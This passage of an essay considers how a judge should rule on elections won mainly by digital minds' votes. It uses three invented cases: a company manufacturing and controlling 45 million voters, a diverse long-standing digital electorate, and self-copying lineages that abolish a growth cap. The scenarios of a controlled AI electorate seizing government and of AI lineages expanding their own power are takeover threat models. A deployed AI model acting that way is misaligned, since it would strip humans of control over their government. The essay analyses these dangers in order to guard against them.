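Suppose a party has just won an election mainly on digital votes, in a country that has not reserved government for humans. A judge must decide whether the party may take office. The three invented elections below show how the tests would work together. In each, 40 million humans and 50 million digital voters choose between two parties, and everybody votes. The law gave digital minds the vote years earlier, the roll contains no false identities, the ballot is secret and the count is honest. The election office publishes separate totals for human and digital voters.

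In Election A, one company made 45 million of the digital voters in the 18 months before the vote. In Election B, digital citizens have voted for twenty years and come from 30,000 lineages, none with more than 50,000 voters. In Election C, the digital voters belong to 200 lineages of 250,000 each, which copied themselves with no outside creator and sincerely agree about politics.

| | Election A | Election B | Election C |
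|---|---|---|---|
| Digital votes for the winner | 98% of 50m = 49m | 58% of 50m = 29m | 90% of 50m = 45m |
| Human votes for the winner | 30% of 40m = 12m | 42% of 40m = 16.8m | 30% of 40m = 12m |
| Result | 61m to 29m | 45.8m to 44.2m | 57m to 33m |
| Winner's lead | 32m | 1.6m | 24m |
| Largest single source of voters | The company, 45m | A lineage of 50,000 | A lineage of 250,000 |
| Lead without that source | −11.2m | At least 1.55m | At least 23.75m |

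### Election A: one company's voters

The procedure gives the judge no reason to intervene in Election A, but the removal test does. If the company's 45 million voters split like the other digital voters, 98% of them, or 44.1 million, chose the winner and 0.9 million chose the loser. Without them, the winner has 61 − 44.1 = 16.9 million of the remaining 45 million votes and trails by 11.2 million. The secret ballot hides how the company's voters actually split, but this hardly matters because only a million digital voters chose the loser. Even if the company made all of those, its other 44 million voters backed the winner, who would still lose without the company's voters, with 17 million of the remaining 45 million votes.

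A result can depend on new voters and still be fair, as Grant's did in 1868. The judge therefore has to ask whether these voters had a claim to vote before the company acted, and whether the company controls how they vote. They had no earlier claim. Suppose the company's training records show rewards for supporting the party, and that when an examiner tells 1,000 randomly chosen volunteers that the company has changed sides, 900 of them switch too. If the same share of all 45 million would switch, the company's directors can move about 40 million votes from one party to the other with an announcement.

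Election A is a takeover because the company supplied enough voters to decide the result and controls their votes. Its voters are also exactly half the electorate. If they vote together, all other voters, human and digital, can at most tie with them. At 2.5 million new voters a month, the company could have a majority within weeks.

The verdict would change if the evidence of control were missing. Suppose the records contain no sign of political training, and the volunteers don't follow the company when it changes sides but do leave the party over a broken promise. The removal test gives the same figures, but the company has enlarged the electorate without controlling it. The winner should take office, and the law should stop anyone from adding voters on that scale again.

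If the evidence does show control, a constitutional court could annul the election on the ground that the law itself failed to guarantee a free vote, a ground the Venice Commission leaves open. In a country where no court has that power, the judge would have to certify a government that has no right to rule.

A rerun with the same roll would elect the same party again, so the court would also have to reduce the weight of the company's voters temporarily. They favour the winner by 43.2 million votes and everyone else favours the loser by 11.2 million, so they would still decide the result if each of their votes counted for more than 11.2/43.2 of a full vote, or about 26%. If their votes were restored in five equal yearly steps, each would count for 20% in the first year, which is below that level, but 40% in the second. Alexander and Simon want regular reviews whenever the law suspends a dangerous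 mind, and the court should also hold them when it suspends part of a vote. It could restore the votes in full once the voters ran on hardware the company didn't own and no longer switched sides when the company did.

### Election B: a human majority loses

In Election B, most humans voted against the winner, by 23.2 million to 16.8 million. Nothing else about the result should trouble a judge. If a lineage of 50,000 had voted unanimously for the winner, removing it would still leave a lead of 1.55 million. A judge would have to remove 32 such lineages to produce a tie, which would be justified only if somebody had directed them all, and their agreement is not evidence of that.

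Shared origin doesn't explain much of the result either. No lineage includes more than 0.1% of digital voters, so two picked at random have at most a 0.1% chance of sharing a lineage. If each lineage voted as a bloc, independently of the others, the average correlation between digital voters' votes would be at most 0.001. The effective number of digital voters would then be at least 1,000, compared with about 400 for American voters. News that swayed many lineages at once would lower that number.

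The digital voters also split 29 million to 21 million, and they have had twenty years to change their minds, so the judge has no reason to examine their training.

Humans can still change the government. The winner would have lost its majority if 2% of human voters (800,000 people) had switched sides. The losing party took 58% of the human vote and needed just over 60%, so both parties have good reason to court humans before the next election.

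The only remaining complaint is that most humans wanted somebody else, but large groups often prefer a losing candidate. Exit polls suggest that Barack Obama won re-election in 2012 with about 39% of the white vote, and no court asked whether white voters had separately consented. A judge could annul Election B only under a law that reserved government for humans, and this country gave digital minds the vote two decades ago.

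### Election C: voters who copied themselves

Suppose the 200 original minds in Election C and their copies doubled in number every year, reaching 50 million after about eighteen years. The legislature then capped the growth of the digital electorate at 2% a year. The winning party campaigned to abolish the cap and lawfully does so once in office.

No single lineage decided this election. Each one gave the winner 90% of its votes, 225,000 to 25,000, which added 200,000 to the lead. The judge would have to remove 121 of the 200 lineages to reverse the result, and could do that only by treating them as one actor because they want the same thing.

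The digital voters do think alike. If each lineage voted as a bloc but independently of the rest, the effective number of digital voters would be 200. The real figure must be lower, since 200 lineages choosing at random would almost never split 180 to 20. But they probably agree because of a shared interest, since most of them want to keep copying themselves.

Abolishing the cap is much more worrying than the election itself. On polling day, a party with every human vote would have needed 10% of the digital vote (1/2 − 40/100) to tie, which is exactly the share the losing party had.

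| At the next election, four years later | Digital voters | Digital support needed by a party that every human backs |
|---|---|---|
| The 2% cap stays | 54 million | 13% |
| Digital voters double every year | 800 million | 47.5% |

With the cap in place, humans could hope to win over a few million digital voters. Without it, they would hardly affect the result.

Christiano would probably accept the victory, since every voter had an equal say and nobody controlled the others. One defeat doesn't make humans a persistent minority, but abolishing the cap probably will, and the government would then lose some of its authority over them.

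Arneson could not reach a verdict until the new government had a record. If the government divides a fixed welfare budget equally among all citizens, an increase from 90 million citizens to 840 million cuts each share by 89%. That could starve humans who live on the payments. If the digital workforce made the country rich enough to support everyone, the same policy might be defensible.

On Pettit's view, humans have a grievance unless the constitution firmly protects their incomes. Digital voters also have one if a human minority can permanently limit their freedom to have descendants.

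The winner of Election C should therefore take office, but a court should be able to stop it from choosing the voters who will decide whether to re-elect it. The court could let copying resume but make the new copies wait until after the next election to vote, which would postpone the problem by one term. Shulman and Bostrom suggest a stronger remedy, which is to have copies share votes. This would keep the total digital vote at 50 million, however many copies were made, until the law let the copies' shares grow. A court should impose either rule only if the constitution already limits a government's power to remake the electorate, so a country should adopt that limit before anyone wins an election on a promise to remove it.

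### Which failures void a result

The tests start with public records and then move to voters' minds, and a judge should go no further than the evidence requires. In Election B the records show that no creator or lineage decided the result, so the judge need not examine voters' preferences. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar argue that an agent whose moral competence and autonomy are indistinguishable from ours should be presumed equal, without first facing a battery of tests. Examining the company's files before its voters' minds fits that presumption.

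| Finding | What the judge should do |
|---|---|
| Fraud or ineligible votes may have changed the result | Void it |
| One actor created the decisive voters and controls their votes | Void it |
| One actor created the decisive voters, but they are free of it | Let the winner govern; limit further voter creation |
| The winner changes the electorate, or takes sole command of the armed forces, to stay in power | Let the winner govern; block or delay the measure |
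| Voters think alike, but nobody directs them | Issue a warning |
| The digital electorate is growing fast, with no outside creator | Issue a warning, and step in if the winner removes the limits |
| Most humans voted for the loser | Nothing, unless it happens at election after election |

A warning shows the judge where to look for hidden control and the legislature what to fix. It doesn't affect the winner's right to govern, and even several warnings together don't justify annulment. If a new digital electorate is growing quickly and votes almost unanimously, the judge has good reason to search for someone directing it, but the result should stand if a thorough search finds nobody.

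### Who should judge

The winners should not judge their own election. In 2014 a candidate for the parliament of Wallonia, in Belgium, narrowly missed a seat and asked for a recount. A committee of newly elected members agreed that his complaint was well founded, but the full parliament, including his direct opponents, voted to reject it. In 2020 the European Court of Human Rights ruled that the procedure had not been impartial. A newly elected digital parliament would have the same conflict of interest, and so would an outgoing human parliament that would stay in office if the result were annulled.

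An ordinary court doesn't fully solve the problem, since every judge is either human or digital and will live under the winner. In *United States v. Will* (1980), every available judge had a stake in the case. Congress had cancelled pay rises for federal judges in four successive years, and some of the judges sued. Federal law normally disqualifies a judge with a financial interest, but the U.S. Supreme Court applied the Rule of Necessity, under which a judge with an interest must hear a case that nobody else can. It ruled for the judges on two of the years and against them on the other two.

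All of those judges had the same interest. Human and digital judges might have opposing interests, so whoever chose the judges could end up deciding who governs. One possible model for the court is the English mixed jury. Constable's *The Law of the Other* traces how resident foreigners could have their lawsuits against English natives tried by a jury of half natives and half foreigners, until the practice was abolished in 1870. An election court could likewise have five human and five digital judges.

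It would then need a rule for ties. If a tie let the result stand, five digital judges voting together could save the company's victory in Election A, and if a tie annulled the result, five human judges could overturn Election B. Foreign judges are a partial answer. The president of the European Court of Human Rights appoints three of the nine judges on Bosnia and Herzegovina's constitutional court, and those three may not be citizens of Bosnia or its neighbours. The winner of a digital election could not tax foreign judges or switch them off, but they would still be human or digital and might worry about the same dispute arising at home.

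Bostrom and Shulman describe another kind of outsider, a "treaty bot", an AI system built to enforce an agreement between parties that don't trust each other. The two sides could build it together and make its workings clear to both. But the more skilled side might hide a flaw that the other couldn't find. To avoid this, the less skilled side could design the system and the more skilled side could inspect it. Humans would probably be the less skilled side and might not be able to design a good enough system.

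Such a system would be more useful for establishing facts, such as how many voters the company made, than for deciding what makes a government legitimate. Bostrom and Shulman also point out that opponents can more easily agree on a neutral source of facts before they know whom its findings will favour. The same applies to judges, so a country should appoint them and publish the tests well before the campaign, when each side might still need protection from the other.

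### Evidence to collect before polling day

There may be very little time to challenge a result after the vote. The Venice Commission recommends three to five days for lodging an appeal and the same for deciding it at first instance, with more time for complex matters such as campaign finance. It also says courts should settle disputes over voter registration before voting begins. Most of the case against the winner of Election A is about registration, so it should be settled before the vote, because nobody could investigate 45 million minds in a week.

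A public register, updated monthly, would help most. It should record who ordered and paid for each digital voter, which mind the voter was copied from, when it first ran and who owns its hardware. Even opponents of AI personhood might support this, since two of them, Hoel and Aguirre, recommend registration.

The company in Election A made far more voters than it needed. Every 100 of them gave the winner a net 96 votes, so about 11.7 million were enough to overcome the 11.2 million deficit. At 2.5 million a month, the company passed that number in its fifth month, more than a year before polling. With a register and ordinary opinion polls, the other side could have gone to court while the roll could still be changed.

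An independent office should also hold sealed copies of the training records, including records of minds that developers deleted, because a company that won power could destroy the originals. The office should run mock elections before the campaign starts, because after that the volunteers would know that their answers might decide who governs. If it uses a digital inspector, it could publish the inspector's source code, as Bostrom and Shulman suggest, so that both sides can check it.

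Finally, the election office has to decide in advance how to group the ballots. Separate totals for human and digital voters made the removal test easy in Election A. If the office had published only the overall result of 61 million to 29 million, the company's voters could have given the winner anywhere from 16 million to 45 million votes. Removing those voters could then have left the winner anywhere from 45 million votes ahead to 13 million behind. Totals for each large creator would be even more useful, if the groups were big and varied enough to keep individual votes secret.

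### The cost of each error

The judge can make two mistakes, installing a takeover or annulling a fair win. Let *p* be the probability, on the evidence, that the result is a takeover. Let *T* be the harm of installing one and *F* the harm of annulling a fair result. Annulment does less expected harm when *pT* is greater than (1 − *p*)*F*, which means when

*p* > *F* / (*F* + *T*)

If both mistakes are equally bad, the judge should annul when a takeover is more likely than not. If allowing a takeover is nine times worse than annulling a legitimate result, a 10% chance of a takeover is enough. If it is 999 times worse, perhaps because nobody could ever undo it, the threshold falls to 0.1%. Hardly any evidence could make a judge 99.9% sure that a result was legitimate, so the judge would annul almost every digital victory. Algeria's generals reasoned in much this way in 1992.

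The harm of a takeover could be great. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse see a case for giving digital people rights, but warn that some rights could make a takeover easier by giving them more legitimate power. A controlled electorate would have the powers of the police, the courts and the treasury from the day it won.

But annulling a fair win can also do permanent harm. In Election B, it would discard the votes of 29 million digital citizens and 16.8 million humans, who made up more than a third of the winner's support. This would be close to what Bradley and Saad call wrongful disenfranchisement, since the digital citizens would learn that their votes counted only when they lost. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar compare excluding artificial persons who share in society's work to treating them as "beasts of burden". After such a ruling, 50 million digital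 citizens would have little reason to keep trusting elections, and a human government that had annulled one defeat might annul another.

A court can reduce the harm of a mistaken installation by putting conditions on the winner. It could require joint human and digital command of the armed forces, fix the date of the next election and delay votes for newly created minds. If those conditions cut the harm from nine times *F* to *F*, the threshold for annulment rises from 10% to 50%. A fair winner would lose little by accepting the conditions, so they suit doubtful cases and Election C. They wouldn't be enough in Election A, because the company's 45 million voters would still follow its orders at the next election.
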